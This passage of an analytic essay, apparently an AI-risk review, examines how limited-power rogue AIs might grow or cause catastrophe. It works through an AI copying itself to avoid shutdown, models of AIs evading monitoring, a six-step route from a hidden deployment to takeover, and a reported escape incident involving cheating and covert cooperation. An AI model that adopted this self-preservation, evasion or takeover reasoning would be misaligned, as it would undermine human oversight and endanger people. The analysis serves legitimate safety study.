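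The argument therefore needs a reason why the AI would outgrow its rivals, which include companies, governments and other AIs. The AI might reinvest everything it earned and ignore laws that slowed its competitors. But an AI in hiding can't easily borrow from a bank or advertise for customers, and people who discover it will try to take back what it has.

### Expansion for the sake of safety

Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on AI risk have focused on AIs that carry out their assigned objectives in unforeseen and disastrous ways. In his view, they have neglected the possibility that an AI would see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. An AI with modest aims could have this motive too. Having only local power may even make its position worse, because it could alarm people without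 being able to stop them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rogue AI runs in one data centre and humans have a 20% chance each year of finding it and shutting it down. If it has copies in two data centres, humans must find both in the same year to eliminate it. The chance of that is 4% if the discoveries are independent and the AI replaces any copy it loses. Making the second copy carries a 10% risk of exposing everything, so the AI's total risk of being eliminated in the first year is about 14%, which is still lower than 20%.

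A third copy would cut the yearly risk to 0.8%, again at a 10% risk of exposure. An AI that cared only about the coming year would stop at two copies, but one that wanted to survive for ten years would make the third, because this would cut its risk over that time from 34% to 17%. It would not make a fourth, because that would add more risk than it removed.

So fear could push an AI to expand well beyond what its goals require, though the pressure weakens as the AI becomes more secure. But if humans found the third copy, they could not easily tell whether it was a backup or part of a planned attack, and they might search harder. That would raise the AI's yearly risk and give it a reason to make a fourth copy after all. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

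### Why the weakening side might fight first

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because war destroys things the two sides could have shared, there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. Each side may have private information about its strength or determination and an incentive to bluff. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still face a commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break the deal later.

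Preventive war is Fearon's most important example of a commitment problem. A side that is growing stronger can't commit to not demanding more later. The weakening side may therefore attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it never expects the other side to attack. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

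Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that had seemed different. His general condition is that fighting is unavoidable if the rising side's expected winnings from war are about to grow by more than the two sides together would save by staying at peace.

Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide in every period, forever. A unit in the next period is worth 0.9 units now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units today. War destroys 20% of the stream and the winner keeps the rest. Humans would win a war with probability 0.90 now and *p′* from the next period onwards.

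Fighting now is worth 0.90 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 units to humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole unit this period. From the next period on, it will concede only what humans could expect from a war at the new odds, 0.8*p′* per period. Those later shares are worth 0.9 × 0.8*p′* × 10 = 7.2*p′* today, so the best possible peace is worth 1 + 7.2*p′*. Humans do better by fighting if this is less than 7.2, that is, if *p′* is below about 0.86.

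A drop of only four percentage points in the humans' chance of winning can therefore start a war. If *p′* is 0.6, the best peace is worth 5.3 units to humans, far less than the 7.2 they expect from war. Both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave humans 0.8 units per period and the AI 0.2 to war. Humans would get 8 units in total instead of 7.2, and the AI would get 2 instead of 0.8. But humans know in advance that the AI would no longer accept 0.2 from the next period, because it could then expect 0.32 units per period from fighting.

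The example makes several strong assumptions:

- Humans and the AI each act as a single side, and both know the present and future odds.
- The loser gets nothing, forever.
- Each side cares only about the average number of units it can expect.
- The shift in power happens once, and only war can prevent it.
- The AI sets the terms of any deal.

The threshold depends heavily on that last assumption. In Powell's version, the weakening side makes the offers, so humans would keep everything that both sides saved by avoiding war, and the threshold drops from 0.86 to about 0.61. Between those two values, peace depends on which side has more bargaining power.

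Patience makes war more likely, because a generous offer today matters less to people who care about the distant future. If humans valued a unit in the next period at 0.99 units now, they would fight if *p′* fell even slightly, below 0.896. If they valued it at 0.5, they would fight only if *p′* fell below 0.55. A more destructive war changes the threshold less than one might expect. If war destroyed 40% of everything, the threshold would still be about 0.81, because the AI would also have to concede less in later periods.

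"War" in this example could mean anything from cutting off a data centre's electricity to bombing it. While an AI is weak, humans may be able to shut it down easily and with little risk, so acting early could be their safest option. But at the odds in the example, they would also accept a 10% chance of losing everything. The AI would end up with either nothing or the whole world, even if it might have been content with a small share.

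### How to change the result

Slower change can prevent the war, although humans still lose power. Suppose the humans' chance of winning falls from 0.90 to 0.60 over ten periods, three percentage points per period. The AI can now make up for each drop by offering humans more in the current period, starting with 0.94 units, so they never do better by fighting. But once the decline is over, they receive only 0.48 units per period. If their chance of winning kept falling, their share would fall with it.

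A binding guarantee works better. When *p′* is 0.6, humans will keep the peace if the AI gives them the first unit and guarantees them at least 0.69 units in every later period. The AI would still do much better than it would by fighting now. But something has to enforce the guarantee after the AI becomes stronger.

Fearon notes that the rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. An AI might hand over processors if humans could check that it had no others. He also points out that the weakening side would have no need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. Humans might try to make this commitment with an automatic shutdown system, but the AI would have to believe that they would not disable the system when the time came.

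Monitoring helps when humans fear a shift in power that isn't coming. Suppose they think *p′* is equally likely to fall to 0.6 or stay at 0.9. The best peace is then worth 6.4 units on average, so they fight. If inspectors could find out which value was right, humans would fight only if it was 0.6, because at 0.9 peace is worth up to 7.5 units. But if the AI is about to become much stronger, an accurate inspection gives humans a reason to attack. Monitoring does more good if it also lets humans enforce a limit on the AI's growth and so keep *p′* above the threshold.

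Peace also requires that monitoring not take too many resources. Powell describes a separate cause of war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. If humans kept the whole unit in every period but had to use 0.3 units of it to guard against the AI, peace would be worth 7 units to them, and they would choose to fight even if the balance of power never changed.

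Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out depends partly on chance.

### Conflict and escalation between humans and AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this theory to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker AIs would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. Goldstein thinks war is a serious danger in the wide range between.

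Goldstein expects the balance of power to shift quickly because companies keep training AIs with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. But a sudden jump in an AI's test scores may not suddenly improve its chance of winning a war, which also depends on things like factories, weapons and allies. His evidence is stronger for fast growth in AI capabilities than for the abrupt shifts in military power that are hardest to bargain over.

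A deal can itself shift the balance of power, as when humans let an AI improve itself or the AI accepts an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it would shift power to a limited degree. The theory he draws on leaves more room for compromise. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger, and they never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. When Powell adapts the model so that war destroys a fixed fraction of everything, only a large jump in power guarantees a war. If war destroys 20%, one side's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points. Humans and an AI might therefore be able to negotiate over self-improvement in small steps, though the steps could still add up to a great loss for humans.

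Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and many humans may refuse to believe they could lose. Suppose humans think they have a 90% chance of winning and the AI thinks it has a 50% chance. If war destroys 20% of everything, humans will want at least 0.72 units per period and the AI at least 0.4. These demands total 1.12 units, more than the one unit available to share.

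An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. Suppose humans would win with probability 0.9 if they attacked first but only 0.6 if the AI did. To hold back, humans would need at least 0.72 units per period and the AI would need 0.32, which again adds up to more than one. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, he says, leaders did not reason that way. He thinks these advantages more often make other disputes harder to settle.

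A conflict over one data centre could also be hard to keep small. People have often limited their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would share few such boundaries. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own to protect, and the data centres they run on may be in human cities.

In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if a side is more than 50% sure the other will too. To make limits easier to agree on, Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also mentions publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy in return.

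Humans might not be on the same side in such a conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence, and warns that commitment problems could lead one to attack before its rival succeeds. A misaligned AI with limited power would then face divided opponents, some of whom might want its help.

### A model of AIs that build other AIs

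Power could also shift without a fight, through the work that AIs do to build their successors. David Johnston modelled this for the research group EleutherAI in August 2026. He divides AI development work into cooperative work, which helps humans oversee and correct future AIs, and uncooperative work, which makes this harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. Johnston classifies work by task, so a model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks does 5% uncooperative work.

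Let *q* be the uncooperative share of AI labour, *c* the cooperative share (1 − *q*), and *h* the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The main equation is

*q′* = 1.75 × (*U*/*F* − *q*)

where *F* is all new AI labour, *U* is the uncooperative part of it, and 1.75 reflects how quickly new models replace old ones. The rate of change *q′* is per unit of growth in AI labour and not per month. Fast and slow AI progress therefore lead to the same place, and only the dates differ. As AI labour grows, *h* shrinks towards zero.

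New uncooperative labour has two sources. One is leakage, which happens when humans or cooperative AIs accidentally build uncooperative ones. The other is self-propagation, in which uncooperative AIs produce more of their own kind. Together they generate

*G* = 0.062 × (*c* + *h*) + *r* × *q*

The 0.062 is the leakage rate. The number *r* measures how well uncooperative labour reproduces compared with cooperative labour, and EleutherAI's central estimate is 1, meaning that both reproduce equally well. Developers stop a fraction *f* of the flow *G*, so *U* = (1 − *f*) × *G*. Most of what they stop is wasted work, and they turn the rest into cooperative labour, which gives *F* = *c* + *h* + *rq* − 0.7*fG*.

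The fraction *f* depends on a race between detection and evasion. Humans and cooperative AIs find problems and then fix them. Uncooperative AIs develop ways to avoid detection, and AI systems also become harder to observe simply because they grow larger and more complex. With EleutherAI's central estimates, slightly rounded, the equations are:

- Known problems that nobody has fixed yet: *b′* = (*c* + *h*)/*F* − 1.27*b* − *b*
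- Fixed problems: *s′* = 1.27*b* − *s*
- Hidden problems: *e′* = 1 + 2*q*/*F* − *e*

The 1.27 is the speed at which developers fix known problems, and the 2 means that uncooperative AIs are twice as productive at evasion as cooperative ones are at detection. The last term in each line reflects that a fixed amount of monitoring or evasion counts for less as AI labour grows. Developers stop the fraction *f* = *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*).

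The uncooperative share starts at 5%, on the estimate that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of cases and miss an equal amount. On the central path it settles at about 25%. At that point human labour no longer matters, and developers see only about a third of the uncooperative work. Leakage adds 0.05 and self-propagation 0.25, for a total of 0.30. Developers' fixes stop about 19% of this, leaving 0.24. Since total new labour is about 0.96, the uncooperative share stays at about 25%.

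A small change can upset this balance. As the uncooperative share grows, evasion increases and monitoring decreases, so each further increase meets less resistance. Johnston found that uncooperative labour takes over completely if it reproduces only 3 to 4% more effectively than in the central estimate. Other single changes keep its share below 10%, his somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk.

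| Change to the central estimates | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Self-propagation 3 to 4% higher | Full takeover |
| Self-propagation more than 30% lower | Under 10% |
| Leakage from cooperative AIs cut by half | Under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Under 10% |

Faster fixes have limited value because developers can fix only what they have found. Even extremely fast fixes alone can't bring the share of uncooperative AIs much below 8%. The starting share has no effect on the long-run result.

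These figures depend on a large simplification, which EleutherAI acknowledges. The model treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, but most misbehaviour today is not. For example, an AI that lies about having finished a task doesn't make its successor any more likely to lie. EleutherAI expects misbehaviour to become more self-propagating, and the simplification is a crude way to allow for this. If only a tenth of misbehaviour is self-propagating, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%.

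The other estimates are uncertain too. When EleutherAI drew several of them at random from plausible ranges, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. Johnston himself puts little weight on the outputs as predictions.

Taken literally, the central result is a case of limited AI power, since the uncooperative share of AI work stops at a quarter. But the model is least reliable at that point, because it does not allow for such a large group starting to attack the cooperative AIs, or for alarmed developers moving money from building AIs to controlling them. A quarter of all AI work is also not the same as a united faction with a quarter of all power, since much of that work could consist of unrelated bad habits spread across many models.

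Developers would probably get some warning. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the model, points out that uncooperative AIs would have to hide perfectly to leave no evidence. In the random runs, the chance of staying below 10% rose from 35% to 60% if, when AI labour matched human labour, developers saw no more misbehaviour than they do today, and fell to 29% if they saw more. A clean record is therefore only weak reassurance, and every good path in the runs had a bad one that looked almost the same.

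### From a hidden deployment to control of an AI company

Ajeya Cotra described a more specific way for AI power to grow in an August 2026 essay. She had just helped to investigate the July incident in which, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports, the company's models escaped their isolation during tests and broke into another company's systems. Compared with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier, she felt that this was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Her route has roughly six steps:

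1. AI agents set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that could expose it.
3. The company keeps training more capable models, and the agents recruit them.
4. The new models hide the deployment better and enlarge it.
5. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control both the company and the development of future AIs.
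6. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these AIs, which lets the agents seize physical power.

Cotra expects AIs to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover by then, though some readers thought she had. Even if each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole route would have only about a 12% chance of succeeding, which is still a very large risk for a single company to create.

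The route avoids the preventive war in the earlier example because humans won't attack something they don't know about. It also seems easiest to stop at the secrecy step, because the agents must at first hide from security and monitoring systems they have not yet weakened. A company that watches its agents closely might catch a deployment in its first days. Its chances are worse at the later steps, when the agents may have tampered with those systems.

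Cotra's third step assumes that the company carries on as before, which OpenAI did not do after the July incident. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring of internal agents, tightened security and slowed its research. But OpenAI was reacting to a break-in it had discovered. A well-hidden deployment would give a company no such reason to slow down, and Cotra fears that future agents will cover their tracks better.

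It is also unclear whether the agents would want any of this. In July they were trying to cheat on a test, and an agent that cares only about its current task has little reason to build something that lasts for years. Cotra replies that many of them helped one another even when doing so didn't help with their own tasks, which looks like the beginning of a shared aim. But helping other agents with the same test is very different from staying loyal to a group through several generations of models.

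The agents would also have to pass that loyalty on to more capable successors without anyone noticing. In terms of EleutherAI's model, Cotra's route requires uncooperative AIs to reproduce themselves at least about as well as cooperative ones, and nobody has measured whether they can. Johnston calls for experiments on this, such as tests of how traits pass from one model to the next.

The last step, seizing physical power, is the vaguest. A group of AIs that ran an AI company would control its research and products, but soldiers and police would still answer to the government. The AIs could seize physical power only if the armed forces could not operate without the company's models, or if the AIs could use weapons that the government did not control. A government could block this step by keeping its weapons and command systems independent of any single AI supplier, even if it knew nothing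 about the deployment.

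## The view that a contained episode could still cause a catastrophe

An AI doesn't have to keep gaining power to do enormous harm. It might control a few thousand computers for a week and then lose them all. But governments, companies and other AIs might react to it in ways that do far more damage than it could have done alone. Someone can therefore expect humans to defeat every rogue AI and still expect a catastrophe.

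A global catastrophe kills a large part of humanity or wrecks civilisation across most of the world, but it is existential only if it permanently ruins humanity's future. Some of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues graded stop short of extinction, including two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure and a large war.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat disasters of this kind as chains in which a local failure spreads, efforts to stop it fail, the damage reaches civilisational scale, and recovery fails too. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, because proving that an AI could start a crisis doesn't prove that the crisis would spread.

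### Blaming the wrong country

Suppose an AI breaks into a country's power and transport systems, and people die. If the government blames a rival state and retaliates with military force, the conflict could escalate into a war that kills millions.

Investigators could plausibly mistake an AI's attack for a state's. The AI could use stolen passwords and foreign servers, as a state's hackers do, and investigators might not think to look for an AI acting without human direction. Sienicki and Sienicki add that military leaders can take errors for deliberate acts, and that some uses of automation leave them less time to check.

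The weakest step is from blame to a large war. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did roughly $10 billion of damage worldwide. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military but responded with sanctions and criminal charges. An attack that killed people directly would put more pressure on leaders, though they would still have reasons to avoid a war with a nuclear power.

An unlikely step on the way to catastrophe offers less protection if the crisis keeps recurring. To use invented numbers, suppose a government blames a rival in half of such episodes, retaliates with force in 10% of those, and 10% of those retaliations lead to a catastrophic war. One episode then has a 0.5% chance of causing catastrophe, but 20 episodes together have almost a 10% chance.

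### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

The American research organisation RAND has studied how officials might reason in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the same scenario, held over two months from spring 2025 with different participants each time. The participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

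Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held very senior posts, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between runs, with officials making up all 11 participants in the fourth but only one of the 12 in the third. The current officials came from the intelligence agencies and from the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce.

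In the first turn, participants learned of a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, with similar attacks reported worldwide. Participants had to recommend a response and ways to prevent further attacks without being told who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. Participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate. Participants reviewed their earlier advice and recommended what to do next.

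Their advice in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also deter Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess could undermine the response that was needed.

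Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. Participants wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could shut down only the right machines, and they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first. They also leaned towards more aggressive action because they were uncertain about further attacks.

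In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. All four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the chaos. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far.

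Participants wanted to know where the agents came from and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. Attribution was hard partly because much of the AI expertise is in private companies and officials would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

They had several problems with communication. They could not negotiate with an AI whose aims they did not understand. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials might be unable to trust calls to companies and allies. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

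An exercise like this shows how people reason in a scenario but doesn't measure how likely the scenario is. RAND's team decided that the AI would spread worldwide and that investigators would identify it within a week. In reality, identifying it might take an hour or a year. The exercise does make one step in the chain of events more believable, since experienced people felt pressure to choose between incompatible responses before they knew whom they were fighting. It gives little evidence about whether a real government would then start a war.

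### Damage to power, water, health and finance

An AI could damage essential services even if hurting people wasn't its goal, for example by taking over computers that a hospital or water company needs. Vast numbers of people would die only if the damage spread to other services, repairs failed, and the shortages outlasted people's supplies of water, food and medicine.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways that many services can fail. One service can bring down another, as when a power cut silences the phones that engineers need to organise repairs. Or several services can fail together because they share a weakness, such as the same faulty software. A shared weakness can also defeat the backups. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that several layers of AI safety measures help much less if the same conditions defeat them all.

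The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that repairs would fail. Most blackouts end within days because crews can restart equipment or bring in replacements from elsewhere. To cause a catastrophe, the damage would have to last for weeks or months and be so widespread that little outside help was available. An AI with only local power would struggle to cause such damage unless it could keep sabotaging the repairs.

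This step becomes stronger as societies rely more on AI. If one company's models ran the power grid, the banks and the hospitals, people might not know how to run these services without the models, and switching off a rogue AI could itself cause some of the damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will leave people less time to respond and make failures harder to fix.

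### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A government hunting a rogue AI might seize data centres, monitor everyone's communications and suspend ordinary legal protections. These emergency powers would lead to lasting tyranny if the government's leaders kept them after the threat had passed, used them to disable courts and elections, and made themselves impossible to remove.

The early steps have happened without AI. In February 1933 a fire destroyed much of the German parliament building, and police arrested a man at the scene. The next day Hitler's government persuaded the president to suspend basic civil liberties, and the decree remained in force until 1945. But governments often give up emergency powers. Most lifted their Covid-19 lockdowns, for example.

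A rogue AI would provide an unusually durable excuse, because it is hard to prove that no copies of it survive. Two groups of RAND's participants raised related concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches in large numbers of networked products.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the damage would be permanent. Dictatorships have ended because they lost wars, because their leaders died, or because soldiers refused to fire on crowds. AI could prevent some of these endings. Sienicki and Sienicki note that surveillance and automated decision-making may increase the influence of whoever controls them, and automated police might never refuse an order. Even so, a tyranny in one country would leave other countries free. It would permanently ruin humanity's future only if it spread almost everywhere and nothing ever brought it down.

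### Disruption that makes waiting AIs act

A contained episode could also create an opportunity for other AIs. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how this might happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training rewards good performance, and an AI that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because doing so helps it gain influence. Developers might therefore train and deploy many such AIs without realising it. At first the AIs would mostly make themselves useful and look harmless.

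A few AI systems would fail badly from time to time. In Christiano's examples, an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and a law-enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. People would broadly understand the danger but find it hard to measure and expensive to fix. If they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more.

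Eventually, society might depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. Once such a failure is possible, influence-seeking AIs may care more about what they will control after a collapse than about keeping their place in the existing order. He expects the collapse to begin during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems go wrong and make the crisis worse. More systems then face conditions unlike those they were trained for and also start to fail, while frightened people make further mistakes.

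Carlsmith similarly suggests that misaligned AIs might behave well long after deployment, until other AIs had disrupted civilisation enough to make seizing power worth the risk. Under the simple rule from earlier, an AI attempts takeover if its chance of success exceeds the value of behaving. Suppose an AI values behaving at 0.5 and has a 10% chance of success. A crisis raises that chance to 40%, because the people who would resist are busy. It also lowers the value of behaving to 0.3, because humans may no longer be able to provide what the AI wants. The AI now attempts takeover, although neither change would have been enough alone. Many AIs could reach the same conclusion at once without communicating, because they would all be watching the same crisis.

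Some of the systems in Christiano's cascade might simply malfunction, and people could repair or replace those. The influence-seeking ones are worse because they would still be there after the collapse, and he thinks humans probably could not get rid of them. He sees this as the key difference between such a collapse and an ordinary accident or war.

The weakest step is the assumption that, before the crisis, misaligned AIs already hold so many important jobs that humans can't cope without them. If that is true, an earthquake could set off the same collapse, so the contained episode matters less than it seems to. Otherwise, the waiting AIs would mostly fail when they attacked, and would reveal themselves. Christiano gives no probability for the cascade and says that any precise picture of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. His broader worry is that people will keep introducing influence-seeking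 AIs and be unable to weed them out.

### Recovery from collapse

Societies have recovered from terrible disasters, as Europe did after the Black Death killed perhaps half its population. Deaths can't be reversed, but survivors can usually rebuild, so even a disaster that killed most people might not be existential.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether each of three catastrophes would lead humanity to die out within about a generation.

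| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left. Stored food and other supplies would give survivors time to learn to farm and fish. Probably one to two billion people today are already subsistence farmers. Survivors would also live in scattered groups, so a drought that killed one group would spare others. If eight million people lived in 800 groups, each group had a 99% chance of dying out, and the groups' fates were independent, the chance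 of all of them dying out would be only about 1 in 3,000.

Humanity could survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. In a separate rough draft, Rodriguez estimated that returning to today's level of technology from a hunter-gatherer existence would take 100 to 3,700 years, or up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She put the chance of success at 97% to 99.99%. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* gives her estimate as roughly 90% to 97% after a nuclear disaster that killed 90% to 99.99% of people. Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably quite wrong, and she later became somewhat more worried that technology would stagnate, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

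Rodriguez calculates the higher range by assuming that only natural threats could stop the recovery, and that these have a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction each year. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving a recovery that took 100 years, but only about a 4% chance of surviving one that took 33,000 years.

Archaeology offers some support for optimism about recovery. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates to study 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and about a third cut activity by more than half. By the end, 40% had returned to at least 90% of their earlier level. Populations that suffered downturns more often were better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. But these were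 regional declines among people who mostly produced their own food, so they are weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse among people who depend on electricity and global trade.

Modern societies may be more fragile for that reason. David Manheim argues that a certain kind of complexity can make a civilisation so fragile that its fragility becomes a source of existential risk. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* criticises treating recovery as a single event, since a rebuilt civilisation can collapse again. With a 95% chance of recovering each time, humanity would have a 77% chance of recovering from five collapses in a row. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) recommends stores of essential knowledge and seeds, which could improve those odds, though survivors would have to find the stores and understand them.

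None of this research covers an enemy that is still active. Rodriguez's scattered groups are safe partly because no one is hunting them. Her argument therefore applies well to a war or blackout that a defeated AI leaves behind, but poorly to Christiano's cascade, in which capable AIs survive the disaster and might prevent recovery. It also has little bearing on tyranny, since a population can survive intact and still be unable to remove its rulers.

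### When indirect harm counts as existential risk

If an AI's break-in led to a war that killed a billion people, and civilisation then recovered, AI power-seeking would have caused one of the worst events in history but not an existential catastrophe. The outcome would even count against Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking will lead to permanent disempowerment, because the AI would never have come close to taking over.

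If civilisation never recovered, AI power-seeking would have helped to cause an existential catastrophe. This still would not fit the fifth premise, which requires the power-seeking itself to grow until humans have no power left. A permanent human tyranny would not fit it either, because almost everyone would lose control of the future to other people rather than to AI. Rejecting the fifth premise therefore does not rule out every way AI power-seeking could end in existential catastrophe.

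A takeover by waiting AIs would count fully in the premise's favour even if humans had already defeated the AI that started the crisis, because the premise is about power-seeking "in aggregate".

An estimate of the risk from AI should count only how much AI raises the chance of each disaster it might set off. If two rival states already had a 1% chance of fighting a catastrophic war in some decade and rogue AIs raised it to 3%, AI would account for the extra two percentage points. A forecaster who added the risk of this war to a separate estimate of nuclear risk might also count it twice.

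Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply an 8.1% chance that AI power-seeking does more than a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering humanity. If a fifth of those cases led to the collapse of civilisation, and humanity failed to recover from a tenth of the collapses, this would add about 0.16 percentage points of existential risk to the 5.4% from permanent disempowerment. If humanity failed to recover from any of the collapses, it would add about 1.6 points.

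## Could humans physically take back what an AI had seized?

People could recover from an AI disaster much more easily if they could first switch the AI off. The simplest reason to think they could is that AI runs on machines that people operate.

### What an AI needs to keep running

A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Its processors overheat within minutes if the cooling stops, and technicians have to replace the parts that fail. New chips come from a few factories that depend on suppliers around the world. Humans can cut off the power, cooling, repairs or chips without understanding or outthinking the AI, for example by opening a circuit breaker.

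*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production facilities and electric power. Losing any one of them would end its global reach, though it might survive in one region with only some.

An AI also needs people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when that will change. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people, although nobody has counted.

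Greater intelligence would not remove these needs by itself. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, point out that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory. For example, an AI can't use software to close a switch that only a human hand can move. It might persuade somebody to close it, but the attempt could fail or expose the AI. Gruetzemacher builds on this idea, arguing that engineers don't have to outsmart the AI if they can block its reliable methods of attack and leave it only the risky ones.

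### When people can and can't cut it off

The optimists' case is strongest when people know where the AI is, there are few copies, and the machines' operators are willing to turn them off. A small rogue deployment inside an AI company may meet all three conditions once the company discovers it. This is why METR could conclude that a determined shutdown effort in early 2026 would have ended such a deployment.

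If an AI has many copies in unknown places, switching off every computer that investigators find may not be enough. Suppose they have a 99% chance of finding each copy, and the searches are independent. They then have a 90% chance of finding every copy if there are 10, 37% if there are 100, and 0.004% if there are 1,000.

Shutdowns do more harm when a rogue AI shares infrastructure with essential services. A data centre that runs the AI may also hold a hospital's records and a bank's accounts. Its operators can isolate the infected machines if they know which ones are infected. Otherwise they have to choose between leaving the AI running and cutting off the hospital. Operators in another country might refuse to act, or might not believe the warning.

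The people trying to stop the AI may also depend on the machines they want to turn off. They need phones and electricity to organise a search for copies of the AI, and they may need other AIs to recognise them. People could still shut the machines down, but this dependence limits how long they can keep them off.

### How well AIs can copy themselves

Hidden copies are a problem only if AIs can make them. *RepliBench* (2025) tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication. The models showed many of the skills needed but did not yet pose a credible threat, partly because they struggled to set up copies that would last.

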